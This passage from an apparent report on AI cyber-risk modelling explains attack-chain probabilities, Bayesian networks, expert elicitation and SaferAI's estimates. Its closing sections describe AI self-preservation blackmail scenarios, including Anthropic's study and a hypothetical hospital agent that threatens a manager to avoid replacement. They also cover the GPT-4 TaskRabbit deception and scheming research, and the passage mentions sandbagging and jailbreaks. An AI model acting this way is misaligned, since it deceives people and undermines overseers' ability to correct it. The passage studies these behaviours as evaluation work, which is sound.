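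That is correct if each step requires completing all the steps listed before it. But the report also says that the listed order need not match the order of a real attack. Experts may also find the question hard to answer. Someone estimating how often criminals spread through a network should picture only the hospitals where the criminals have already gained administrator rights, which are probably the weaker ones. An expert who pictures an average hospital instead is again treating the steps as independent.

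### One hard step

The steps in a real attack are rarely equally difficult. Suppose four independent steps each work 90 per cent of the time and a fifth works only 5 per cent of the time. The whole attack then works 3.3 per cent of the time. A model that made all four easy steps certain to work would raise the attack's chance of success to 5 per cent, while one that only improved the hard step, to 50 per cent, would raise the attack's chance of success to 32.8 per cent.

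Perfecting a step that already works with probability $q$ can multiply the product by at most $1/q$, which is 20 for the hard step and 1.11 for each easy one. For a similar reason, SaferAI saved work by not asking for uplift estimates on steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. Perfecting one such step would raise the product by at most 18 per cent. Skipping these estimates matters more when a chain has several such steps, since perfecting three would raise the product by up to 63 per cent.

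An attack can't succeed more often than its hardest necessary step, the bottleneck, however the steps are related. If an evaluator shows that this step works at most 5 per cent of the time, the whole attack also works at most 5 per cent of the time. This is the best mathematical argument for the bottleneck assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

The ceiling can rise quickly, though. According to the language-model estimators in SaferAI's model of an attack on a large infrastructure facility, the AI of the time couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but a model able to complete the hardest benchmark tasks probably could, which would raise the chance of a successful attack. This is the kind of jump the arithmetic would produce, although the reasoning comes from a language model and not from observations of attackers.

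### Why one model raises many steps

A criminal group using AI will probably use the same model, or a few similar ones, throughout the attack. If that model is better than expected at gaining administrator rights, it is probably also better than expected at spreading through the network. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that a model with valuable skills for creating malware is likely to have valuable skills for evading detection too. They report that most current risk models still assume independence, which they say is rarely justified.

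Suppose an attack has five steps, and evaluators think a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak at this kind of work. A strong model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, and a weak one 30 per cent. The strong model therefore completes the attack 59 per cent of the time and the weak one almost never does, which gives an average of 29.6 per cent. Evaluators who treated the steps as unrelated would multiply the 60 per cent average for each step and get 7.8 per cent, which understates the risk almost fourfold.

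SaferAI reduces this error by making each step's estimate depend on the model's benchmark score. If the score separates strong models from weak ones, the estimates already account for much of the connection between the steps. They don't account for connections that come from abilities the benchmarks don't test. The team used two benchmarks of technical hacking tasks and found no suitable one for social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information).

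A mistake in the testing can also affect every step. Murray and colleagues point out that if evaluators fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, the risk estimates will be too low in all the scenarios at once. They expect the probability of such a failure to matter more than any other parameter if analysts add it to the risk models.

Some early successes can also make later success less likely. For example, intruders who get in clumsily may leave traces that help the security team stop them later. SaferAI's models don't capture this because they record each step only as a success or a failure. For model capability, however, the correlation between steps is mostly positive, so assuming independence will usually underestimate the probability of a long attack.

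Correcting the assumption of independence takes a lot of information. Among $n$ parameters, $n(n-1)/2$ pairs might be related. That is 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten, the number of risk factors in SaferAI's model of ransomware against a small enterprise. Even knowing all 45 pairwise relationships wouldn't determine the probability that every step succeeds, because three or more steps can be related in ways that don't show up in any pair. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence may add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them, which they see as a practical argument for using few parameters.

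### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers have long needed to combine the probabilities of connected events. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

To build a fault tree, analysts start from a bad outcome, such as "staff cannot treat urgent patients" at the hospital, and work backwards to its possible causes. They join causes with an AND gate if all of them are necessary and an OR gate if any one is enough. The simplest calculation multiplies the probabilities at each AND gate, which assumes the causes are independent. Analysts can add a shared cause as a separate event, but Murray and colleagues consider fault trees less good at handling shared causes, feedback and uncertainty about the numbers.

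An event tree works forward from an initiating event, such as a criminal getting onto one hospital computer. Each subsequent step succeeds or fails, with a probability that can depend on what happened earlier. The tree can therefore represent an intruder whose clumsy first step succeeds but causes a later one to fail. But the tree grows quickly. Ten steps with two outcomes each can produce 1,024 endings, though far fewer if every failure stops the attack.

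A Bayesian network is a diagram in which nodes represent uncertain quantities and arrows show which quantities influence others. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values that the nodes pointing to it can take. For the strong-or-weak model, an analyst would draw one node for the model's strength, with arrows to all five steps. The network would give a probability of 29.6 per cent for the whole attack, because it treats the steps as independent only once the model's strength is known.

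Analysts can also update the same network with evidence. Suppose the attackers complete the first two steps. With a strong model, this happens 81 per cent of the time, and with a weak one 9 per cent, so the probability that the model is strong rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The chance that the attackers complete the remaining three steps is then 66 per cent, whereas an analyst who assumed five independent steps at 60 per cent each would still put it at 22 per cent.

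*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious use of these networks. It criticises developers' thresholds for treating a model as safe below a fixed level of capability and risky above it. The proposed network instead combines evidence about model capabilities, attackers, defences and deployment to give the probability that cyber risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Test results would update some nodes, and incident reports or expert estimates would update others.

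Because one node can feed several threat scenarios, analysts wouldn't need to describe every scenario perfectly from the start. They could also work backwards from an outcome to its most likely causes, or vary one input at a time to see which capability or defence matters most. For the hospital, they could test whether better-protected backups would reduce the risk more than a stronger refusal from the model.

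A Bayesian network represents only the dependencies its builders draw, so leaving out an arrow assumes independence. SaferAI uses these networks with small fault and event trees inside them. In its cyber report, Murray and colleagues describe their networks as somewhat underparameterised. The networks can estimate the chance of a successful attack but not, for instance, how success at any given step changes the odds at another.

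Adding arrows increases the number of probabilities that analysts must estimate. A node with two possible states and ten two-state parents needs a table with 1,024 rows. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers changing tactics after defenders react to them. In the threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small and medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. They add that a network will become obsolete unless analysts regularly review its arrows as well as its numbers.

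### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

Adding factors to a threat scenario can't make it more likely. Suppose that in one scenario, criminals disrupt care at a regional hospital system next year. In a second, criminals who have lost their income from smaller victims use an AI model to do the same thing during a holiday weekend, when few security staff are at work. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because whenever it happens, the first happens too. It may well seem more likely because it supplies a motive, a method and an opportunity.

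The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them could have misread a comparison between the two. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

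Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with composite scenarios, because they have to add details to make them testable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI plays a part in 40 per cent of successful hospital attacks, that 30 per cent of those happen on a holiday weekend, and that lost income is the motive in half of those holiday-weekend attacks. A scenario with all three details then accounts for 6 per cent of successful hospital attacks. An evaluator who asked experts how likely that scenario was, without first asking about hospital attacks in general, might get an answer several times too high.

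A detail can still make success more likely *within* the scenario. An attack may work more often on a holiday weekend, when fewer staff are on duty, than on a Tuesday morning, even though fewer attacks happen on holiday weekends. So a test on a thinly staffed network can give a high success rate for a rare combination of circumstances.

### How finely should evaluators divide an attack?

One reason to divide an attack into steps is to make people consider each obstacle, which helps guard against a persuasive story. Murray and colleagues add that narrow steps are more self-contained and easier to estimate, and that evaluators can often match each one to a single benchmark. They also note that a detailed model shows which steps contribute most to the risk, and therefore where a safeguard or further research would help most.

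But experts can often judge a broad outcome better than its parts. A specialist may know roughly how often ransomware groups get into hospital networks without knowing how often each method works. The broad estimate also includes methods that a risk model built from a list of particular methods will inevitably leave out.

Murray and colleagues also warn that combining separately estimated steps may not produce a coherent real-world scenario. Suppose one expert imagines criminals getting in through an ordinary employee's account. They succeed 70 per cent of the time and then gain administrator rights 20 per cent of the time, for a combined chance of 14 per cent. Another expert imagines them stealing an administrator's account, which works 10 per cent of the time but makes the next step 90 per cent likely, for a combined chance of 9 per cent. If the evaluator averages the experts' answers for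 each step and then multiplies the averages, the result is 22 per cent. That is higher than either expert's estimate and corresponds to neither an ordinary employee's account nor an administrator's.

SaferAI partly addresses this by taking all the values in each simulated calculation from a single expert, so one expert's method of entry is never combined with another's next step. In the example, this would give an average of 11.5 per cent. This method doesn't help if the same expert imagines an ordinary account when answering the first question and a stolen administrator's account when answering the second.

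Extra steps also compound small biases. If experts underestimate the probability of every step by a tenth, their estimate will be 59 per cent of the correct figure for a five-step attack and 35 per cent for a ten-step attack. Including a step that attackers could skip also makes the total too low. An unnecessary step with a 70 per cent success rate would reduce the 7.8 per cent estimate to 5.4 per cent. SaferAI therefore leaves out steps that merely help the attacker and steps that would count the same obstacle twice.

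In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues divide each model fairly coarsely, into at most 14 main steps taken from the tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They decided against a detailed attack tree for one typical network because one network couldn't represent a whole class of victims, little data exists about particular set-ups, and the number of estimates might have been unmanageable. They divide a main step further when AI would affect some of its methods differently from others, and keep it whole when nobody knows how the attackers would proceed, as with state espionage.

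The drawback is that each question becomes harder to answer. An intruder might spread from machine to machine many times in one attack, and the expert has to give a single probability that covers all those moves, even though later ones may be easier because the same method works again.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that current data justified more complexity, and worried that fine detail would give a false sense of accuracy. That is a good reason to keep the main estimate coarse, but detailed analysis can still be useful. A hospital choosing between better backups and stricter account controls needs to know which step of an attack each would affect, even if it can't trust the overall estimate.

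### Attackers can take another route

The conjunction fallacy makes people overestimate the probability of a detailed story. Even if they calculate that probability correctly, they can still underestimate the probability of the harm by treating the two as the same. Criminals who can't get into a hospital one way may try another, and a model of a single route leaves out the others.

Suppose there are three ways onto the network, each of which works 30 per cent of the time, and that the rest of the attack then succeeds 41 per cent of the time. A model of just one route gives 12 per cent. If the criminals can try all three and the routes are independent, the chance of getting in is

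$$1 - (1-0.3)^3 = 0.657,$$

and the chance of the whole attack is 27 per cent. The analyst has to count the later steps once, after combining the ways in. Treating the routes as three separate complete attacks would give 33 per cent, because it would let the criminals retry the later steps as if nothing connected those attempts.

Dependence affects alternative routes in the opposite way to a chain of steps. If careless hospitals leave all three routes open and careful ones close all three, trying more routes doesn't help the criminals, and the chance stays at 12 per cent. An analyst who assumes independence everywhere may therefore underestimate the chance of completing the necessary steps and overestimate the benefit of having several ways in.

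Analysts can add a leak term, which is the probability that the harm happens in some way the model doesn't describe. In the example with one hard step, the described path succeeds 3.3 per cent of the time. Adding an independent leak of 5 per cent would raise the total to 8.1 per cent, with more than half of that coming from undescribed routes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. This omission is less serious because their steps are broad, so an expert estimating "gains initial access" can have several methods in mind.

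A bottleneck also stops protecting a target if attackers can get around it. If breaking in is the hard step, its 5 per cent success rate limits only the groups that have to break in themselves. Others can buy access from criminals who specialise in breaking in, whom SaferAI models in a separate scenario. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues suggest linking that model to the ransomware models in future work. Evaluators could then estimate how much AI raises the risk to a hospital by helping access sellers, even if it doesn't help the ransomware group break in.

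## How are test results calibrated against real attackers and real risk?

Suppose a model takes control of the imitation hospital network in 30 per cent of runs. That rate applies to an attacker with the tools, time and skill that the evaluators provided, who may be stronger or weaker than the criminal group in the scenario. Even if the two are well matched, the test covers only one imitation network, while a risk estimate needs the success rate across real hospitals.

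### Matching the test to a named attacker

RAND, whose scale SaferAI uses for its attackers, labels the five levels OC1 to OC5 and designed them to rank operations. Murray and colleagues use them to rank attackers by treating an OC3 actor, for example, as one that carries out OC3 operations at most. They give these resources for each level:

| Level | Who attacks | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
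| OC1 | One amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | One to three people | About $10,000 |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to $1 million, and existing attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | A leading cyber-capable institution | No figure given |
| OC5 | The top-priority cyber unit of a leading state | No figure given |

The hospital attackers are at OC3. A fair test of what they could do would include tools built around the model, long runs, many retries and a person who steps in when the model gets stuck. A few prompts in a chat window would be closer to a test of what OC1 attackers could do.

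Money alone no longer separates these attacker levels well. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so a hobbyist with $1,000 could afford five. If a model succeeds in nearly every run, five attempts are about as good as five thousand. Evaluators who varied only the budget would then see no difference between a hobbyist and a crime syndicate, even though the hobbyist lacks infrastructure, accomplices and knowledge of how to profit from a captured network.

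Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance from a model through better prompts, added tools or more computing time. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching this effort to what the relevant attackers would realistically invest and could obtain. A low score caused by a broken tool or a badly worded prompt is not evidence of safety, because almost any attacker would fix the problem. The evidence is much better if the score stays low after months of specialist work.

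Refusals are part of the same decision. Testing a model with reduced refusals, sometimes after extra training in the dangerous skill, assumes that the attacker can get past them, but some attackers will fail. Suppose a hobbyist succeeds in 5 per cent of attacks without AI and 25 per cent with an unrestricted model, but gets past the refusals only one time in five. The hobbyist's overall success rate is

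$$0.2 \times 25\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 9\%,$$

whereas a test with the refusals off would give 25 per cent.

Murray and colleagues suggest including this probability of access in their risk models as a multiplier. They left it out of the first version because frontier models were still easy to jailbreak. The multiplier should apply only to the risk that AI adds, since a hobbyist who can't get past a model's refusals can still attack without AI.

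The maintenance agent's test should use the permissions, tools and supervision that a real contractor would give the agent, because there is no attacker to match.

### How too much help can hide uplift

Suppose the model takes over the network in 5 per cent of runs with plain prompts, 30 per cent with tools that an OC3 group could build, and 60 per cent after a laboratory's own specialists have worked on the model for months. For an OC3 group, the 5 per cent figure understates the chance of success sixfold. The 60 per cent figure overstates it twofold, though it could be the right figure for a state.

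Extra help can raise success rates while either raising or lowering the measured uplift. Suppose OC3 teams succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI and 30 per cent with it, a threefold uplift. If the evaluators give every team a professional's detailed plan of attack, the rates might rise to 40 and 50 per cent. The higher success rate makes the model look more dangerous, but its uplift falls to 1.25 times because the plan already contains much of what the model would have supplied. If only the teams with AI get the plan, the evaluators compare 10 per cent with 50 per cent and credit the model with the plan's contribution. The control group should therefore have everything the AI group has except the model, and neither group should have anything the named attacker would lack.

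Evaluators use human baselines to compare the performance of a model, or of a novice using it, with that of a skilled person. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may treat expert performance as a natural threshold. If a novice with a model falls well short of it on a key task, the task is still a bottleneck. This assumes that danger begins only near expert level, which suits tasks where one mistake ruins the whole attempt. It suits ransomware less well, because a group that attacks 200 victims a year can do a lot of damage with a 2 per cent success rate.

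The baseline also depends on the pay, time and tools that evaluators give the people who set it. Unpaid specialists with one hour and no internet access will set a much lower baseline than well-paid ones with a week and their usual tools. The same model could therefore reach "expert level" in one study and miss it in another.

### Tools that arrive after the test

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests either leaving a margin for this improvement or treating the result as valid for a limited time. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if the model's success rate reaches 40 per cent. If better tools typically add 15 points within a year, a score of 30 per cent is too close to that threshold to be acceptable.

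Evaluators may be able to estimate the margin from earlier assessments if a model improves only slightly on the last one, but they need new experiments after a large jump in ability. The margin matters more when a developer releases a model for anyone to run, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, because nobody can recall downloaded copies, whereas a company that hosts its own model can retest it and add restrictions.

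The tested model sometimes differs slightly from the released one because training continues during the assessment. Some developers test an earlier version and then use automated measures to check that later changes are small. The Frontier Model Forum considers these techniques not yet reliable, which is a further reason for a margin.

### Starting from a world without AI

The success rate from a well-matched test still has to be converted into a yearly risk. SaferAI does this by estimating the risk without AI, then estimating how a model of a given ability would change each part of that risk.

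In its fullest example, which closely resembles the hospital scenario, OC3 groups attack firms of 75 to 250 employees with ransomware. Murray and colleagues put the baseline at 10 groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives roughly $102 million of damage a year.

Each number comes from both records and judgement. For the ransom, the team started from a survey by the security firm Sophos and worked out an average payment of $550,000. Two other firms reported that about 30 per cent of victims pay, so the team used an average of $165,000 per successful attack, then added $650,000 for recovery costs. The Sophos survey suggested that a higher share of victims pay, 56 per cent or more, perhaps because it asked companies about their worst incident.

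It also checked whether the results made sense together. They imply about $210,000 of ransom income a year for each member of a ten-person group, before costs, which the team considered plausible. If all the affiliates (criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others) in its wider count earned at the same rate, they would collect about $600 million a year, fairly close to one firm's estimate of $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. These checks could catch a tenfold error, but they can't show that each figure is right, because overestimating the number of groups and underestimating the ransom would cancel out.

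Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their method paper that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. For the maintenance agent, an evaluator could compare the AI with a human contractor doing the same job, since people also delete backups by mistake. But the evaluator would learn little from that comparison about an agent that deliberately works around its permissions.

### From a benchmark to an expert's estimate

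To measure AI ability, SaferAI examined about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has no such solve times, so a language model ranked its tasks in four ways, the team combined the rankings, and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the result.

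The ranking lets the team describe an imaginary AI model by the hardest task it can solve more than nine times in ten. The team asks the experts how likely criminals at this level would be to succeed at this step if they had full access to such a model. The experts answer for several tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers form a curve relating the model's ability to the probability of success. They answer similar questions about the number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage.

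For these estimates, SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol, a structured form of expert elicitation whose name stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the material and makes estimates alone, with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their answers and reasons, concentrating on the largest disagreements.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers, with no obligation to agree with anyone.
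4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set.

For every quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the true value is within that range. Asking for the extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence. The ransomware model has ten quantities and five tasks for each, so a full set is 50 estimates per round. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

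Their discussion showed that much of the answer depended on things the benchmarks don't measure. Some argued that the main barrier to joining an established ransomware operation is the need for a reputation, and sometimes a deposit, rather than technical skill. They also disagreed widely about whether a model that is excellent at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom, which neither benchmark tests.

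### Turning ranges into a distribution

The team converts each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attacks it uses a related curve called PERT, whose average is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the curve, which the team fits to the expert's range and stated confidence. With a most likely value of 200 attacks and ends at 100 and 900, the average is 300. It exceeds the best guess because the range extends much further upwards than downwards.

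A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. In each round, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to estimate yearly harm. Many thousands of rounds give a range of possible values for yearly harm.

SaferAI used language models to estimate the yearly harm from ransomware against small firms, with AI as capable as the best of late 2025. The most likely total was about $103 million a year, and the middle 90 per cent of results ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion. This range reflects uncertainty about the average yearly harm. It doesn't show how much harm varies between years, so it can't be used to work out the chance of one catastrophic year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately.

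To use the curves for an AI model, the team also has to place the model on the difficulty ranking. The model with the best available BountyBench result had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, and it had been allowed three tries at each task. The experts' answers therefore apply to a rather different model from the one that earned the score.

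### Results for the nine scenarios

The results below all come from the language models and compare the baseline with the best AI of late 2025:

| Scenario | Expected harm | What lay behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing fraud by a hobbyist | Rose the most | More personal emails, quicker research on victims, many more attacks |
| Data theft | Rose | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
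| Selling access to other criminals | Rose | A drop in part of the model, outweighed by increases elsewhere |
| Denial of service | Rose | The same pattern |
| Ransomware, small firm | Rose | More groups and more successful attacks |
| Ransomware, large firm | Fell | Lower estimated ransoms, and little change in the number of groups |
| Sabotage, small facility | Rose | A better chance of success |
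| Sabotage, large facility | Rose | A better chance of success, though little help with sophisticated exploits |
| State espionage | Fell | Small drops in all four main factors |

AI helped attackers most with getting in, running code on the victim's machines and carrying out the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios. Assuming an AI that could solve every benchmark task raised the estimated risk considerably.

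The two falls in expected harm are suspicious. One possible explanation, which appeared in the language models' reasoning, is that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the language models often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. In the PERT example, suppose the most likely number of attacks rises from 200 to 220, while the low end of the range rises from 100 to 150 and the high end falls from 900 to 300. The average then falls from 300 to about 222, which implies that AI reduced attacks by about a quarter, even though the estimator expected it to increase them.

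### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI used language models to make estimates because a single scenario could take people who know both AI and cybersecurity up to a month of part-time work. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and asked for an estimate from each.

The nine human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, small-firm ransomware, which allows a direct comparison with the language models' estimates. The models' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the models' estimates of groups, attacks and damage are each half the human figure, their total is one eighth of the human total. The humans' estimate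 of the increase in total risk was therefore much larger, in some cases more than ten times the models' estimate.

If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low, but it isn't clear that they were. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The language models made a different mistake, sometimes estimating less uplift from a more capable AI than from a weaker one. Their estimates also varied less than the humans' did, but that may only be because the five profiles used the same model and so weren't independent.

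The humans became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, as one would expect for systems nobody had yet seen, but the language models' estimates showed no such pattern. This is a good reason to distrust the models' uncertainty ranges, even where their best guesses look sensible.

### Three false figures and one reviewer

An expert also reviewed each baseline, and SaferAI tested this process by altering three of the twelve probabilities in one ransomware model. It rewrote the supporting reasons to match and sent the whole set to one of its reviewers:

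| Step | Original | Altered | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three false values, though only mildly to two of them. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. One reviewer and three values are too little evidence for that conclusion. At the 95 per cent confidence level, catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29 per cent. The team had also warned the reviewer that the set might contain false values, which would make anyone read more critically than usual.

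The paper reports comments only on the three altered figures out of twelve. If the reviewer accepted the other nine, the result is impressive, because a random choice of three would be right only once in 220 tries. If the reviewer objected to nine figures in total, there would be a 38 per cent chance that all three altered ones were among them by luck.

The first response may also show anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, since the reviewer moved from 85 per cent only to 60, not to the original 50. The test can show only whether a reviewer agrees with the team. The original figures came with a caveat that the source material was weak, so the reviewer and the team could both be wrong. A better test would use several reviewers who had not been warned beforehand and include errors of different sizes.

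### Measuring the attacker's costs

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues summarise, measured how much AI reduces the resources an attack requires, instead of how much it raises the chance of success. They chose typical attacks based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then divided each attack into stages. With experts' help, they identified the bottlenecks, which they defined as steps that take at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

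Suppose the hospital attackers spend $40,000 on getting in, $30,000 on spreading through the network, $20,000 on reaching the backups and $5,000 on each of two smaller steps, for a total of $100,000. The three expensive steps are bottlenecks. If AI cuts the cost of spreading by 80 per cent, the total falls to $76,000.

Costs are easier to connect to attacker levels than probabilities. If the cost of an attack falls from $50,000 to $9,000, an OC2 group can afford it, and knowing that may be a more useful warning than a change in success rate. Evaluators can also measure hours and spending directly in a test, without asking experts to estimate a criminal's chances of success. Murray and colleagues concede that costs may give a simpler notion of uplift.

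But a cheap step can still be the one that usually fails. If gaining administrator rights costs $5,000 and works one time in twenty, it limits the attack most, yet it would fall below the 10 per cent threshold unless the cost includes failed attempts. The result also depends on how finely analysts divide the attack. Splitting a $15,000 step into two equal parts would put both below the threshold. Analysts must also price expertise and time as well as equipment, which is why Murray and colleagues prefer probability, a measure that works across many kinds of risk.

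The approaches are complementary because the drop in cost helps estimate how many groups will attack and how often, and the chance of success helps estimate how many of those attacks will do harm.

### When the reference points move

SaferAI preferred benchmarks to uplift studies partly because uplift results apply to one model and soon go out of date. Benchmarks stay useful for longer, but only until models can solve every task. After that, the score and the estimated risk stop rising, however much models improve. A model that barely solves the hardest Cybench puzzle would get the same estimate as one that can carry out a 15-hour attack on a well-defended network. Replacing the benchmark means asking the experts all the questions again.

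The experts also get little feedback on their estimates. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 30 per cent of the time. Someone who estimates how an imaginary AI would change a criminal's chances of success may never find out whether the estimate was right. SaferAI gave its experts calibration exercises and had experienced forecasters question their reasons, but being well calibrated on general questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on estimates like these. The discussion stage can also bring the experts' estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

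The AI-free baseline is disappearing as well. Murray and colleagues define it as a world in which no AI available to attackers could solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. In support, they note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5 per cent of Cybench in May 2024. But those five of the 40 tasks probably included some of the easiest, so by their definition, some of their data may date from after the baseline ended.

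If some attackers in the records already used AI, an uplift estimate based on those records will understate AI's total effect. Suppose a group would succeed 5 per cent of the time with no AI, but the records show 8 per cent because some attackers already use it. If a new model raises the rate to 16 per cent, its uplift appears to be twofold, while the uplift from AI as a whole is 3.2-fold. A developer deciding about one release may want the twofold figure, but a government tracking the total effect of AI needs the 3.2-fold one.

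### Why give numbers at all?

Murray and colleagues object to saying only that a model gives attackers "significant" help, even when estimates are this uncertain, because nobody can show such a statement to be wrong. By contrast, if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent records show no change, something in the risk model needs correcting.

Numerical estimates also make it possible to see which disagreements matter. In the small-firm example, replacing the assumption that 30 per cent of victims pay with Sophos's 56 per cent raises the average ransom from $165,000 to $308,000, but raises total damage per attack by only 18 per cent because recovery costs are much larger. The experts could leave that dispute unresolved and focus on the number of groups, where their estimates differed far more.

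Readers may remember "$103 million" and forget the range. Correction is also harder than the tenfold example suggests, because AI, attackers and defences all change together. In Sophos's surveys, the average ransom payment across firms of all sizes fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. If AI had doubled ransoms, a fall of that size could have hidden the effect, though a tenfold increase would still have been visible.

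## When is a scenario too contrived to be informative?

A risk estimate is only as reliable as the scenario it is based on, and critics often dismiss composite scenarios as contrived. Suppose evaluators test the hospital's maintenance agent in a new scenario. The agent reads in the staff email that the IT manager will replace it that night and has been hiding safety failures, and it can't reach anyone else. It threatens to expose the manager unless he cancels the replacement.

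A critic who calls this contrived could mean any of three things. Perhaps no hospital would ever have all these circumstances at once. Perhaps the evaluators blocked every harmless option and put the damaging email where the model was bound to use it. Or perhaps the inbox looked so artificial that the model treated the whole situation as a test. Each fault undermines a different conclusion:

| Fault | What it undermines | What the test can still show |
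|---|---|---|
| The factors would not occur together | Estimates of how much harm to expect | What the model does if they ever do |
| The set-up leaves only a harmful way out, or hints at one | Claims about how often the model chooses harm | That the model can behave this way |
| The model recognises the staging | Claims that it would act the same way in real use | Any skill it demonstrated |

These faults undermine propensity tests much more than capability tests, because propensity tests depend on how the model responds to its situation. A model that takes over an imitation network has the skill to do so, even if it recognised the imitation. Hints do weaken capability tests, though, because a model told where a security flaw is hasn't shown that it could find it.

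A rare scenario can still be relevant if models are used widely enough. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a day, and the blackmail situation arises in one task in ten million. If the model threatens someone in half of those cases, it will make five threats a day. If the situation arises in only one task in ten billion, the model will make one threat every 200 days at the same threat rate. The test measures only how often the model makes a threat once it is in the situation, so the evaluator needs other evidence of how often the situation arises.

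### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known case is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which presents language models as possible insider threats. In its blackmail scenario, a model plays an AI assistant with an objective at a fictional company. An employee may obstruct that objective, and the company's email reveals that the employee is having an affair with a colleague. The researchers classed using the affair to blackmail the employee as harmful behaviour, and they observed the model doing so.

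The scenario combines an objective, an obstacle, compromising information, a way to use it, and pressure to act. Each element is fairly ordinary by itself. Companies give AI assistants access to email, and employees have affairs. It is much less ordinary for the person blocking the model's objective to also be the person whose secret is in the emails it can read.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their study's supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal, put the model under strong pressure, and had other convenient features that encouraged the unethical choice.

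A scenario in which a model must either blackmail someone or fail can still refute the claim that the model would never blackmail anyone. One clear case is enough, and it would matter to a developer who had assumed that safety training prevented such behaviour. But the frequency of blackmail in the test is weak evidence of its frequency elsewhere. Suppose a model blackmails an employee in 80 per cent of runs when the only alternative is to fail, and in 5 per cent when it can also appeal to the employee's superior. A company deciding whether to give the model access to email would need to know which situation is closer to its own. PropensityBench has a similar limitation, because its permitted tool always fails.

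### What apes and AI models have in common

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers reported that chimpanzees combined signs into new phrases. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

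Summerfield and colleagues argue that scenario designers can do the same to AI models. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. Fewer accounts mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model had no access to the web. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so readers can't check whether the researcher gave other hints.

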